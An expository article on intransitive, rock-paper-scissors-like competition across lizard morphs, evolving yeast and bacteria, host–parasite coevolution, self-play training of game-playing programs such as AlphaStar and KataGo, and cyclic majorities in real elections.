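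They checked this against 14 years of field surveys. If three types take turns at regular intervals, each type's share should tend to fall when another's rises. Instead, blue and yellow rose and fell together while orange moved in the opposite direction, as expected if blue and yellow males share a variant. Much of the movement was therefore back and forth between orange and the other two colours, rather than a steady rotation through all three.

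The new genetics makes it easier to explain why the three colours have survived. Corl and colleagues simulated small populations for 1,000 generations, with random changes from one generation to the next. In populations of 100, the old model with three variants lost at least one of them in 91% of trials. A model with two variants, in which 40% of males carrying the blue variant turned yellow, lost one in 3% of trials. When the proportion of yellow males could adjust to the number of orange males, no population lost a variant. The ability to become yellow can survive a shortage of yellow males because blue males carry it too.

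Cycles are harder to reproduce. Some versions of the new model settle into a steady mixture and others cycle. One version cycles every six generations, which is close to the five years observed in the field because most of these lizards live for only a year. The three-variant model took 44 generations per cycle. The field data are therefore good evidence that each type's success depends on which others are common and that the types' shares rise and fall. It is still uncertain whether the shares would keep cycling in constant weather.

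Flexible types also help explain how such a game could begin. If each of the three types needed its own mutation, the second would replace the first before the third arrived. But if one mutation creates two strategies, or adds a third to a population that already has two flexible ones, all three can be present from the start.

Three colours have persisted for millions of years across the species' range, but populations have lost colours at least eight times. Friedman and colleagues link many of the losses to cooler climates. Yellow males father most of their offspring late in the season, so they lose that advantage when seasons are short and cool. Several populations without yellow now consist only of orange males, the type that yellow used to beat. Others keep both orange and blue, which the 2017 payoffs allow because each does better when rare. Populations can also survive without the cycle.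 UC Santa Cruz (2010) reports that two subspecies whose ancestors had three colours now have one.

A new type can also end a long coexistence by beating all the others. European wall lizards had kept three throat colours for more than a million years when a white-throated form appeared. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller and colleagues, 2026) found that the new form had a strong mating advantage and has been displacing the older colours.

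## Descendants that lose to their ancestors

A type that spreads has beaten the types living alongside it, but it never competed with those that died out before it arose. A lineage could improve at every step and still end up weaker than a distant ancestor. The numbered contestants in the first section follow this pattern, since each beat the one just before it and lost to everyone earlier. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, connect this possibility to a puzzle that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called "the paradox of the first tier". Natural selection clearly works over short periods, yet biologists have not found broad patterns of progress over long ones.

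The direct test is to compete descendants against their ancestors. Most ancestors are extinct, but yeast and bacteria survive freezing, so an experimenter can store a sample every few hundred generations, thaw it later, mix it with its descendants and measure how fast each multiplies.

### A yeast lineage that lost its toxin

Buskirk and colleagues studied about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations in glucose-rich medium. To their surprise, a clone (a culture grown from a single cell) from generation 1,000 of one population lost to the ancestor. They then grew clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 together in pairs for 50 generations, starting from different proportions.

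The generation-335 clone was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, enough to grow from half of a mixture of the two to about 87% in 50 generations. The generation-1,000 clone was 1.2% fitter than the generation-335 clone. If the two gains added up, the generation-1,000 clone should have beaten the ancestor by about 5%, but it often lost.

The reason was a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes only to their offspring. The virus carries the gene for a toxin that kills other yeast. An unfinished form of the same toxin makes the host cell immune, so a cell without the virus is vulnerable to the toxin.

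| Clone | Makes the toxin | Is immune to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | Yes | Yes | Often beats generation 1,000 |
| Generation 335 | No | Yes | Beats generation 0 by 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 | No | No | Beats generation 335 by 1.2% |

By the time the lineage lost its immunity to the toxin, its own cells had stopped making it, so the loss did no harm until the experimenters brought back the ancestor, which still made the toxin.

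To check this explanation, the team removed the virus from the ancestor and repeated the contest. The generation-1,000 clone now won by 4.3%, whatever the starting proportions. Mutations in the yeast's own genes had made the clone a better competitor, and only the ancestor's toxin had prevented it from winning.

Losing the toxin had not itself helped the yeast. When the team put the generation-335 virus into virus-free ancestral cells, the cells' fitness did not change significantly. *Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021) explains the loss by noting that a toxin is useless if every competitor is immune. That explains why nothing prevented the loss, but the defective virus also had an advantage over the normal virus within the cell, where about 100 virus particles compete to multiply. The team made cells containing both viruses and bred each line from a single cell at a time, so that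 competition between cells could hardly affect the result, and every line lost its ability to kill.

The virus therefore became better at competing inside cells while the yeast became better at competing with other yeast. Yeast with both improvements were vulnerable to an ancestor that had neither.

### Why the loop does not close by itself

The generation-1,000 clone beats the ancestor if its starting share is above a certain level. Below that level, the ancestor wins because there are more ancestral cells to release toxin.

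A few ancestral cells among generation-1,000 yeast would therefore release too little toxin to avoid being outgrown, so although the ancestor can beat its descendant, it can't retake the population from a small start. The lineage is also unlikely to recover its old defences, since the team never saw a population regain the toxin or the immunity after losing it. So the three clones form a cycle of wins only if somebody mixes them in the right proportions. The three *E. coli* strains in the last section could keep replacing one another because all of them were present from the start.

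### One reversal among many lost toxins

Buskirk and colleagues then tested 142 populations that had evolved from the same ancestor at the same population size. By generation 1,000, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, and about 10% had lost both the toxin and the immunity.

They sequenced the virus from 57 populations that had changed in this way and 10 that had not. All 57 had mutations in the toxin gene, while the other 10 had only one such mutation between them, which did not alter the toxin. But the 57 cases were not all independent. In 42 of them, one of the same three mutations had taken over, and the team thinks all three were already present at low levels in the starting culture.

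Loss of the toxin was therefore common, but it does not amount to a reversal. The ancestor's toxin does not harm a population that keeps its immunity, and a population that has lost its immunity may still win if it has gained enough fitness in other ways or starts out common enough. *Professor Greg Lang highlights experimental evolution of yeast and nontransitive interactions* (Pan, 2025), a student newspaper's account of a talk by Lang, reports one reversal in about 600 populations.

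The reviewers' comments published with the paper by Buskirk and colleagues leave open whether selection must act both among viruses and among cells for a descendant to lose to its ancestor. Greig and Ono think it probably doesn't have to. They reason by analogy with rock-paper-scissors, where a rock that evolved into paper and then into scissors would lose to its distant ancestor with only one set of genes involved.

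### An earlier claim

Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported such reversals in 1983 in yeast grown in chemostats, vessels with a constant flow of fresh medium, which in this case contained little sugar. According to de Visser and Lenski's *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI* (2002), every yeast sample beat the one before it, but later samples sometimes did worse than earlier ones against the original strain.

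Biologists at the time generally assumed that a large asexual population evolves by complete replacement, with each successful mutant taking over before the next appears. If so, Paquin and Adams's samples were ancestors and descendants. Buskirk and colleagues argue that there wasn't enough time for the reported replacements. Even a mutation with an advantage of about 30%, the largest known under these conditions, would need at least 150 generations to spread from one cell through a population of 4 billion. Paquin and Adams reported four replacements in 245 generations in one type of yeast and six in 305 generations in another.

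Several successful lineages were probably growing in the vessel at once, and the samples came from different ones. In that case, Paquin and Adams found a cycle among coexisting lineages. Buskirk and colleagues knew of no other example along a single line of descent.

*Host-Specific Adaptation of Legionella pneumophila to Single and Multiple Hosts* (2025) describes a possible reversal. Bacteria evolved inside host cells, and the same mutations took over in separate populations, which suggests that the mutations were useful. Yet the evolved bacteria had no advantage over their ancestors in direct contests. A reversal could explain this, but the contests may instead have missed something that matters in the bacterium's life cycle.

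### Twenty thousand generations of bacteria

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* is much stronger evidence of progress. It began in 1988 with twelve populations descended from one strain. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* cites an analysis of the first 50,000 generations, in which the bacteria kept improving against the ancestor without reaching a maximum.

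The improvement slowed, however, and de Visser and Lenski considered two explanations. The bacteria might have been running out of useful mutations, or each generation might still have been beating the one before by as much as ever, without those gains adding up in contests against the ancestor.

They tested this over the first 20,000 generations of one of the twelve populations. If the gains add up, how two samples perform against the ancestor should predict how they perform against each other. For example, if one sample grows 1.4 times as fast as the ancestor in direct competition and a later one grows 1.6 times as fast, the later sample should grow about 1.14 times (1.6/1.4) as fast as the earlier one.

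De Visser and Lenski took 21 samples, one from every thousandth generation, and matched each against clones from generations 0, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000. They ran each pairing three times, for a total of 315 contests. Giving each sample and each clone a single score accounted for more than 93% of the variation in the results. Effects specific to individual pairings accounted for less than 2%, no more than measurement error would produce.

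The gains over the four periods of 5,000 generations also added up, within the margin of error, to the final sample's gain against the ancestor. Later bacteria beat earlier ones by about as much as expected from their results against the ancestor, so both the progress and the slowdown were real.

The experiment's conditions made this result more likely. Lenski chose a low-sugar medium without physical structure partly to minimize interactions between types. De Visser and Lenski note that in another of the twelve populations, two types coexisted because each had an advantage when rare.

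One population from the same experiment later split into cells that could feed on citrate, an ingredient of the medium that the ancestor could not use, and cells that still could not. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* compares cells that could not use citrate, from generations 30,000 to 43,000, with a generation-30,000 clone of their own lineage. The later cells mostly did better than the clone when citrate feeders were also present, but without the citrate feeders, their fitness declined over time. They had probably adapted to living on the citrate feeders' waste and become worse at using glucose as a result.

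### Margins that do not add up

More precise measurements show that gains don't add up exactly, even among close relatives in this experiment. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, inserted five mutations that had succeeded early on into the ancestor, singly and in pairs. They matched the resulting strains against one another and the ancestor, with starting shares ranging from about 1% to 99%. In about 80% of the pairs of strains, the margin depended on the starting shares, and it usually shrank as the mutant became more common.

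In several groups of three strains, two of the margins did not accurately predict the third. The error was typically around 20% in either direction over a day's growth. Ascensao and colleagues call any such error "non-transitive", even when it is too small to change the predicted winner and create a cycle.

They explain part of the effect by how long the sugar lasts. A fast-growing majority uses it up sooner, so a rarer strain has less time to gain from any difference in growth rates. Suppose that strains A, B and C grow at rates of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 per hour, and that the sugar runs out when the population has multiplied a hundredfold. That takes 4.6 hours if nearly all the cells are A, but only 3.8 hours if nearly all are B. A strain's advantage is the difference in growth rates multiplied by the time available.

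| Rare strain | Common strain | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.2 × 4.6 = 0.92 |
| C | A | 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84 |
| C | B | 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.77 |

The first two rows imply an advantage of 0.92 for C over B, which is too high. But C still beats B, because the faster strain wins however long the sugar lasts. This mechanism therefore makes margins non-additive but never produces a cycle. In two pairs, Ascensao and colleagues found that the advantage changed sign with the starting shares, which they attribute to some other interaction.

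Experimenters often save work by comparing evolved strains with a common opponent rather than directly with their ancestors. Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, grew about 300 wild yeast strains together for up to 720 generations. The survivors all came from the top 5% by initial fitness, and most had improved on their ancestors. The team measured that improvement by competing both ancestor and descendant against a third, fluorescent strain. Buskirk and colleagues' generation-1,000 clone would probably also have appeared fitter than its ancestor in this test if the third strain made no toxin. Khristich and colleagues had also excluded toxin-producing strains, so their experiment leaves out the one mechanism that has clearly produced a reversal.

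### Running to stay in the same place

Even when each generation beats its ancestors, the population as a whole may not do any better. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, imagines a habitat that always holds 2 million individuals. If half are ancestors and half are descendants with a 70% advantage, one round of competition leaves about 740,000 ancestors and 1,260,000 descendants. Once the ancestors are gone, each descendant merely replaces itself, and the population is still 2 million. In Lenski's experiment, the evolved bacteria outnumbered their ancestors when the two competed but yielded fewer cells when each grew alone.

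The *Red Queen* idea is that a species has to keep evolving just to hold its own, because its competitors, predators and parasites are also evolving, which makes its environment worse. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1973, naming it after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

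In *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008) distinguish two kinds of host–parasite coevolution. In an *arms race*, hosts keep adding defences and parasites keep adding ways around them, so later parasites can infect every host that earlier ones could, and more. Under *fluctuating selection*, parasites adapt to the most common type of host and become worse at infecting other types. A rare type of host then escapes infection and spreads until the parasites adapt to it in turn. An old type that has become rare can then return. As in the game of matching pennies, the parasite gains by matching the host and the host gains by differing.

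Comparing hosts only with parasites of their own time reveals little about either process. Each side's new adaptation may cancel out the other's, so infection rates hardly change while both species evolve, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (2015) explains.

### Contests across time

Researchers separate the two processes by exposing hosts to parasites from the past, the present and the future. In an arms race, later parasites infect the hosts better than earlier ones. Under fluctuating selection, infection rates rise and fall as the time between host and parasite increases.

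The gap has to be long enough. Suppose hosts and parasites go through a complete cycle every eight years, with the parasites one year behind. If infection rates average 50% and vary by up to 20 points, a simplified version of Gandon and colleagues' model gives

infection rate = 50% + 20% × cos(45° × (*d* − 1)),

where the parasites come from *d* years after the hosts.

| Source of the parasites | Infection rate |
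|---|---|
| 3 years before the hosts | 30% |
| 1 year before | 50% |
| Same year | 64% |
| 1 year after | 70% |
| 3 years after | 50% |

A researcher who compared parasites from only one year before and one year after would see a steady rise from 50% to 70% and might mistake the cycle for an arms race. With a gap of three years, the same cycle would show a peak in the present.

In a 2002 experiment, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey let bacteria evolve together with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages from a later point in the experiment than the bacteria infected them better than phages from the same time, which did better than earlier phages. The pattern also held over longer gaps, as expected in an arms race. *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* (2022) describes a similar rise, with the chance of infection growing from 0.05% for phages from day 4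 to 0.4% for day 8 and 1.5% for day 12.

Water fleas in a Belgian pond showed a different pattern. Both the fleas and a bacterium that infects them leave dormant stages in the mud. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) revived these stages from layers up to 39 years old, each covering two to four years.

| Source of the parasites | Average share of fleas infected |
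|---|---|
| Next older layer | 55% |
| Same layer as the fleas | 65% |
| Next newer layer | 57% |

The newer parasites therefore did worse against these fleas than their ancestors had, which fits fluctuating selection rather than a simple arms race. Gandon and colleagues calculate that parasites can do best against hosts of their own time only if they lag less than a quarter of a cycle behind them, so these parasites must adapt quickly.

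The evidence is fairly weak in places. The peak was clear in an experiment that used three parasite samples per layer, but there was no significant overall effect in a second experiment that used one. Although the parasites became no better at infecting the fleas of their own time, their spore production and the damage they did to their hosts' fertility increased steadily.

Fluctuation may be more common outside the laboratory. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (2015), phages from horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. Laboratory phages more often show arms races. Gandon and colleagues suggest that an arms race can turn into fluctuation because the first successful mutations help against most opponents. Once these have spread, further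 gains may come only from specialising, which makes the parasite worse against other hosts.

They also describe a similar loss of old defences in one patient with chronic hepatitis C. The patient's antibodies from 1991 neutralised the virus from 1990 but not the virus from 1977, when the illness began.

Arms races can also stop. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (2014) reviews early laboratory studies in which the bacteria evolved resistance, the phages sometimes evolved to overcome it, and the arms race ended within about one and a half rounds. Each race ended because the bacteria had evolved a form of resistance that the phages could not overcome, often through a change to the surface molecule to which the phages attach.

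## Computer programs trained against their own earlier versions

Many game-playing programs learn by competing against saved copies of their earlier versions, a method called *self-play*. Each improvement also provides a stronger opponent for the next round of training. Programmers can save every version of a program and compare the latest with its predecessors, whereas biologists can compare a lineage with its ancestors only if someone froze them.

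### What self-play assumes

In its simplest form, self-play trains a copy of a program until the copy beats the original by some margin. The copy then becomes the opponent for the next round. This is the replacement rule again, except that each challenger is trained specifically to beat the incumbent.

Balduzzi and colleagues explain why a program needs changing opponents even in a perfectly transitive game. In such a game, the change that helps most against one opponent also helps most against every other, so a single fixed opponent would be enough if the program was given a measure of its exact advantage. Usually it gets only wins and losses. On the logarithmic scale of the Elo system, raising a lead from 0 to 1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 7 to 8 raises the chance only from 99.91% to 99.97%, so a program that far ahead learns almost nothing from its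 results. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched, so that an improvement has the largest effect on the chance of winning.

The method relies on the assumption that a program that beats the previous version also beats all earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, but in an intransitive game a program can improve against the previous version while getting worse against an older one.

### Circling on the disc

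In the disc game, each contestant is a point, and x's advantage over y is x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. Suppose a program at x trains against an opponent fixed at y. The advantage changes at the rate y₂ as x₁ increases and at the rate −y₁ as x₂ increases, so it grows fastest in the direction (y₂, −y₁), which is the opponent's position rotated a quarter-turn clockwise.

In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, so the program moves in the direction (x₂, −x₁). This is at right angles to the line from the centre to the program, because x₁ × x₂ + x₂ × (−x₁) = 0. The program therefore circles the centre.

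Suppose a program starts at (1, 0) and each step is a tenth of the length of that direction. The first step takes it to (1, −0.1), which beats (1, 0) by 0.1. Every later version also beats the one before it. But each step turns the program by 5.7 degrees, so the first 31 new versions beat the original, and the 32nd loses to it because it has gone more than halfway round. After 63 steps the program has completed a lap. Because the steps are straight, each also takes it 0.5% further from the centre, until it reaches the edge of the disc and circles there.

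A programmer who tested the newest version against the previous ten would see ten wins and a hierarchy, and would have to go back at least 32 versions to find the cycle. This fits Cebra and Strang's finding that similar competitors tend to form a hierarchy, except when they gather at a point, like the centre of the disc, where no small change would help a competitor against a copy of itself.

Real games usually combine a cycle with some overall skill. Suppose we add a skill rating to the disc game, and the program gains 0.01 of skill with each step. By its 47th step it is 0.47 ahead of the original in skill, but it is also three quarters of the way round, where its cyclic disadvantage is about 1.26, so it loses. If it gained 0.1 of skill per step instead, it would never lose to an earlier version, although it would still be circling.

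### Games shaped like spinning tops

Self-play has produced very strong programs for several games, including chess and Go, even though these games contain enormous cycles. To explain this, Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as a spinning top, in which height stands for overall strength and the width at each height stands for the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The top is widest in the middle, because there are many different mediocre strategies and each does well against some of the others. It narrows towards the strongest strategies, where skill matters more than style, and towards the weakest, because few strategies lose to everything.

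To measure this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into groups. The first group contains every strategy used in the equilibrium mixture for the full set. They then remove that group and repeat the process with the rest. Among rock, paper, scissors and a feather that loses to all three, the first group contains rock, paper and scissors, and the second contains the feather. Earlier groups are stronger, and a larger group indicates more cycling at that level.

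They applied the method to nine games: noughts and crosses, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, and the video game StarCraft II. For the board games, they built 2,000 search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, some of which played to lose. Each kind came in 50 versions that made different random choices. After they removed programs with identical results, about 1,000 remained per game. In all nine games, the groups were largest at middling strength and small at the lowest and highest strengths.

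In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the groups kept growing as strength increased. Each player in this game divides a number of coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins into an area wins it. With ten coins and three areas, (4, 3, 3) beats (2, 6, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (4, 3, 3). The areas are interchangeable, so a strong player has to be unpredictable about which one gets the most coins.

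### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training with these programs. They started with a pool of the weakest ones and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a program that beat the pool on average. When several qualified, they chose the weakest.

| Type of game | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect hierarchy | Reaches the best program, even with a pool of one | Reaches the best program |
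| Real games | Cycles | Reaches the best program in almost every game |
| Disc game | Cycles | Cycles |

In the real games, pools of intermediate size produced stronger programs before they too began to cycle. Pools above a critical size, which differed from game to game, did not cycle.

A simple game shows why the size of the pool matters. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a weak and a strong version of each sign, and every strong sign beat every weak one. If each new program only has to beat the last one, training can cycle forever through weak rock, weak paper and weak scissors. But if the pool holds both weak rock and weak paper, and a new program must beat both, it has to be a strong sign, because weak scissors lose to rock, weak paper only draws with paper, and weak rock loses to paper.

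Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this works in any game whose strategies fall into such levels, provided the pool is at least as large as the largest level. Finding the size of that level requires working through the whole game, which would also reveal perfect play. The disc game has no higher level, so a pool of any size keeps cycling.

The evidence for the spinning top has some weak points:

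- A thousand programs are a tiny sample of the strategies in even a simple game, and the sampling doesn't guarantee even coverage. The boards were also very small. Looking ahead nine moves covers a whole game of noughts and crosses, so the strongest programs had little room to differ.
- The StarCraft data came from about 900 programs that had trained against one another. Later programs had trained to beat the earliest ones, which therefore looked as if they were playing to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say that this describes that training process rather than StarCraft itself.
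- Random numbers can produce the same shape. The researchers gave imaginary contestants skill ratings from a bell curve and added a random advantage to each pairing. Most contestants had middling skill, so the random advantages decided most of their contests and created cycles there.

In one check that did not depend on sampling, they calculated how long a cycle players of noughts and crosses could create by signalling to one another through their moves. The longest cycle they could guarantee shrank rapidly as they required the players to look further ahead.

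### Training against a mixture

The disc game also shows why training against old opponents helps when no best contestant exists. A program's average advantage over several opponents depends only on their average position, so training against all of them is equivalent to training against one opponent at that position. The versions saved over a full lap average out to roughly the centre of the disc, and no point beats the centre. A mixture of these versions is therefore almost unbeatable, although each of them loses to many others. Programmers who want this protection have to keep all the saved versions, not only the latest.

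Fictitious play, in which a player responds to all of an opponent's past choices, works on the same principle. But if a program plays every old version equally often, it spends many of its games on opponents it beat long ago. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a common compromise. At the start of each game, the method picks the latest version with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses equally among the older ones. Lowering that probability gives the program more varied opponents.

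Another option is to compute the equilibrium mixture for the current pool, train a new program to beat that mixture, and add it to the pool. If one program beats all the others, the mixture consists of that program alone, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the method can stop too early. Three weak programs close to the centre of the disc and 120 degrees apart form an unbeatable mixture, so training ends, even though programs further out would beat an opponent who plays only rock by a larger margin.

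Their solution is to train each program in the mixture only against the programs it beats or draws with. For three points 120 degrees apart, the direction of improvement is then 30 degrees from straight outward, so the programs move apart and each becomes better at what it already does well. If each trained against the program that beats it, they would all move inward and become more alike. The method's weakness is that it will produce a large collection of specialists if every program has some narrow flaw that only one specialist can exploit.

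Balduzzi and colleagues tested these methods on Colonel Blotto with ten coins and three areas, and on a related game in which players place servers to attract customers. To compare two pools, they let each side play its best mixture of programs. The new method did best in both games, equal weights and the equilibrium mixture did about equally well, and self-play did worst. When they counted every version that self-play had produced instead of only the last, it still did worst in the server game but slightly outperformed the two middle methods in Blotto. Self-play had found useful strategies in Blotto as it cycled, and most of its disadvantage came from discarding them.

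A large pool doesn't help much if its members are nearly identical. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) warns that a method that doesn't find varied strategies gets stuck in a local cycle that an opponent can easily exploit.

### The StarCraft league

The best-known attempt to overcome these problems is AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2019 to play StarCraft II. Players build armies while seeing only part of the map, and each kind of unit is strong against some kinds and weak against others.

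DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls "forgetting" the main drawback of self-play. A program that goes round a cycle loses the ability to beat earlier versions of itself. Some strategies are also easier to improve than others, and a program that concentrates on those abandons the rest before it has learned to use them well. The abandoned strategies then seem worse than they are.

DeepMind found that playing against a mixture of past versions was not enough to produce strong programs. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the league that they used instead. It had three kinds of program, which DeepMind calls agents:

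| Kind of agent | Number | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves and all past players | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents | To find the main agents' weaknesses |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | To find weaknesses of the whole league |

The more often a past player beat a main agent, the more often that agent played against it. If a main agent lost 60% of its games to one old version and 20% to another, it would face the first three times as often. This helped the main agents quickly relearn whatever they had forgotten. The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, because a training partner that uses one trick every time can be more useful than a strong opponent that never tries it. The team periodically reset the exploiters to their starting point so that they would find new tricks.

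The agents first learned to imitate human games, which by itself put them above 84% of human players. A penalty later kept them from drifting too far from human play. In Czarnecki and colleagues' picture, such agents start higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer styles of play to cover.

The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In a tournament among all the league's players, the equilibrium mixture gave little weight to old versions, so newer agents had not become vulnerable to their predecessors. The main exploiters also became less successful over time.

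In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared the ways of choosing opponents. Agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating, but the rating alone would not have shown that they forgot more than agents trained in other ways. The researchers measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

The games against people tested the agents less severely than the league did. AlphaStar played anonymously, in 30 to 90 games with each of the three factions, so opponents couldn't study one agent for weak points. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

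Opponents from outside the training process can matter as much as old versions. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of training a league at a card game with chance and hidden information. In most of them, the programs played a growing share of their games against their own past versions. One recipe reserved a minimum share of games for opponents that never changed. It came first on all three measures against outside opponents, but its average place was 17.7 out of 20 in a playoff among the trained programs. The same recipe without the minimum did worst against language models.

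### Language models that write competing programs

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much training against old opponents reduces cycling in *Digital Red Queen*, named after the Red Queen idea in biology. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction each. The last warrior still running wins, so each is designed to make its opponents crash, for example by overwriting their code. Some warriors scatter deadly instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

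OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors, and the best modifications survived. Within each round, a warrior competed for a place only with others that behaved similarly, which kept the collection varied. The champion of a round was the warrior that did best in a battle with earlier champions, all in the same memory at once. The researchers varied the number of earlier champions in the battle, from only the most recent one to ten, and ran the process from 96 different human-written warriors.

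Afterwards they matched the champions of each run in pairs and counted every triple in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Warriors trained against up to ten earlier champions formed 77% fewer such triples in total than warriors trained against only the most recent one.

Like any count of cyclic triples, this one does not reflect the margin of each win. Each result was an average over 20 battles from random starting positions, so chance could decide a close pair and create or remove a triple. Slower change may also explain part of the reduction. With ten opponents, one new champion only slightly changes the opposition the next one faces, so successive champions may have been more alike and less likely to form cycles.

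Cycling didn't prevent progress. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. The share of these warriors that the champions beat or drew with rose from round to round, whether the champions had trained against one past champion or many.

Training against a single target gave much narrower results. For each of 294 human-written warriors, the researchers evolved an opponent to beat it. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or drew with only 28%. One warrior from the longer process beat 80% of them.

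Other researchers still train against one opponent at a time. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models write programs for many games. Each stage of the search uses a fixed opponent, and a stronger program from that stage becomes the opponent for the next. The paper describes this as steadily removing weaknesses, which is safe to assume only if a program that beats the latest opponent also beats the earlier ones.

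### Superhuman Go programs with a losing matchup

If the spinning top model were exactly right, a program far stronger than any human should almost never lose to a weak one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it had used less than 14% as much computing power in training. But it was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle.

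Wang and colleagues contrast this result with the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The two are partly compatible, because KataGo doesn't play perfectly and the upper tip of the spinning top represents perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled no search programs trained to beat one particular opponent, so they would probably have missed a cycle like this one.

KataGo's developer later added such losses to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent of the same kind still won 56% of its games against the retrained program, even when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires. The win rate was lower than before the retraining, so the defence had helped.

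## How common cyclic rankings are

Researchers found the cycle among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs by training a program to look for it. Cycles also appear without such a search, but in most fields they are much rarer than they would be if the results were random.

### What chance would produce

If every result were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, the same share as among Polymath's random dice. With ten contestants, there would be a Condorcet winner about 2% of the time, and about one set of results in ten million would contain no cycles.

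Majority votes among consistent voters produce fewer cycles than coin flips. Suppose there are three options and each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. Three voters can then hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The chance grows with the number of voters but levels off at 8.8%. For a very large electorate it is

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) = 0.0877.

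The one-quarter term is the chance of a cycle if the three pairwise votes were independent. The subtracted term corrects for their dependence. Only one of the three rankings that put A above B also puts B above C, so a majority for A over B makes a majority for B over C less likely.

The chance that there is no Condorcet winner also rises with the number of options. With 25 voters and equally likely rankings, it is 8% with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten.

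Real voters don't pick rankings at random, and in a large electorate even a slight preference in the population usually decides the vote. If 51% of a population prefers A to B, a committee of eleven drawn from it will often vote for B, but an electorate of 100,000 almost never will. A cycle in a large electorate therefore almost always reflects a cycle in the population's preferences. In simulations based on the spatial model, cycles occurred in 5% of elections with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

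### Counting real elections

Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the evidence from real votes and concluded that the paradox's empirical relevance was still unsettled. According to Cebra and Strang, surveys up to that time found no Condorcet winner in roughly 10% of 265 elections, usually ones with few voters. That figure is probably too high, since people are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle. Some well-known examples come from legislatures, such as the American votes on annexing Texas and the Canadian votes on abortion reform, but researchers often had to reconstruct the members' preferences.

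Ranked ballots remove much of the guesswork because voters write down their order of preference. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined three large collections of them:

| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

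Together, that is 16 out of 1,936, or 0.8%.

Totals like these can include elections in which more than half the voters rank one candidate first, which guarantees that this candidate beats every other one head-to-head. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American elections without such a majority. They report that an earlier analysis of 147 of these elections found only one without a Condorcet winner, which is still under 1%.

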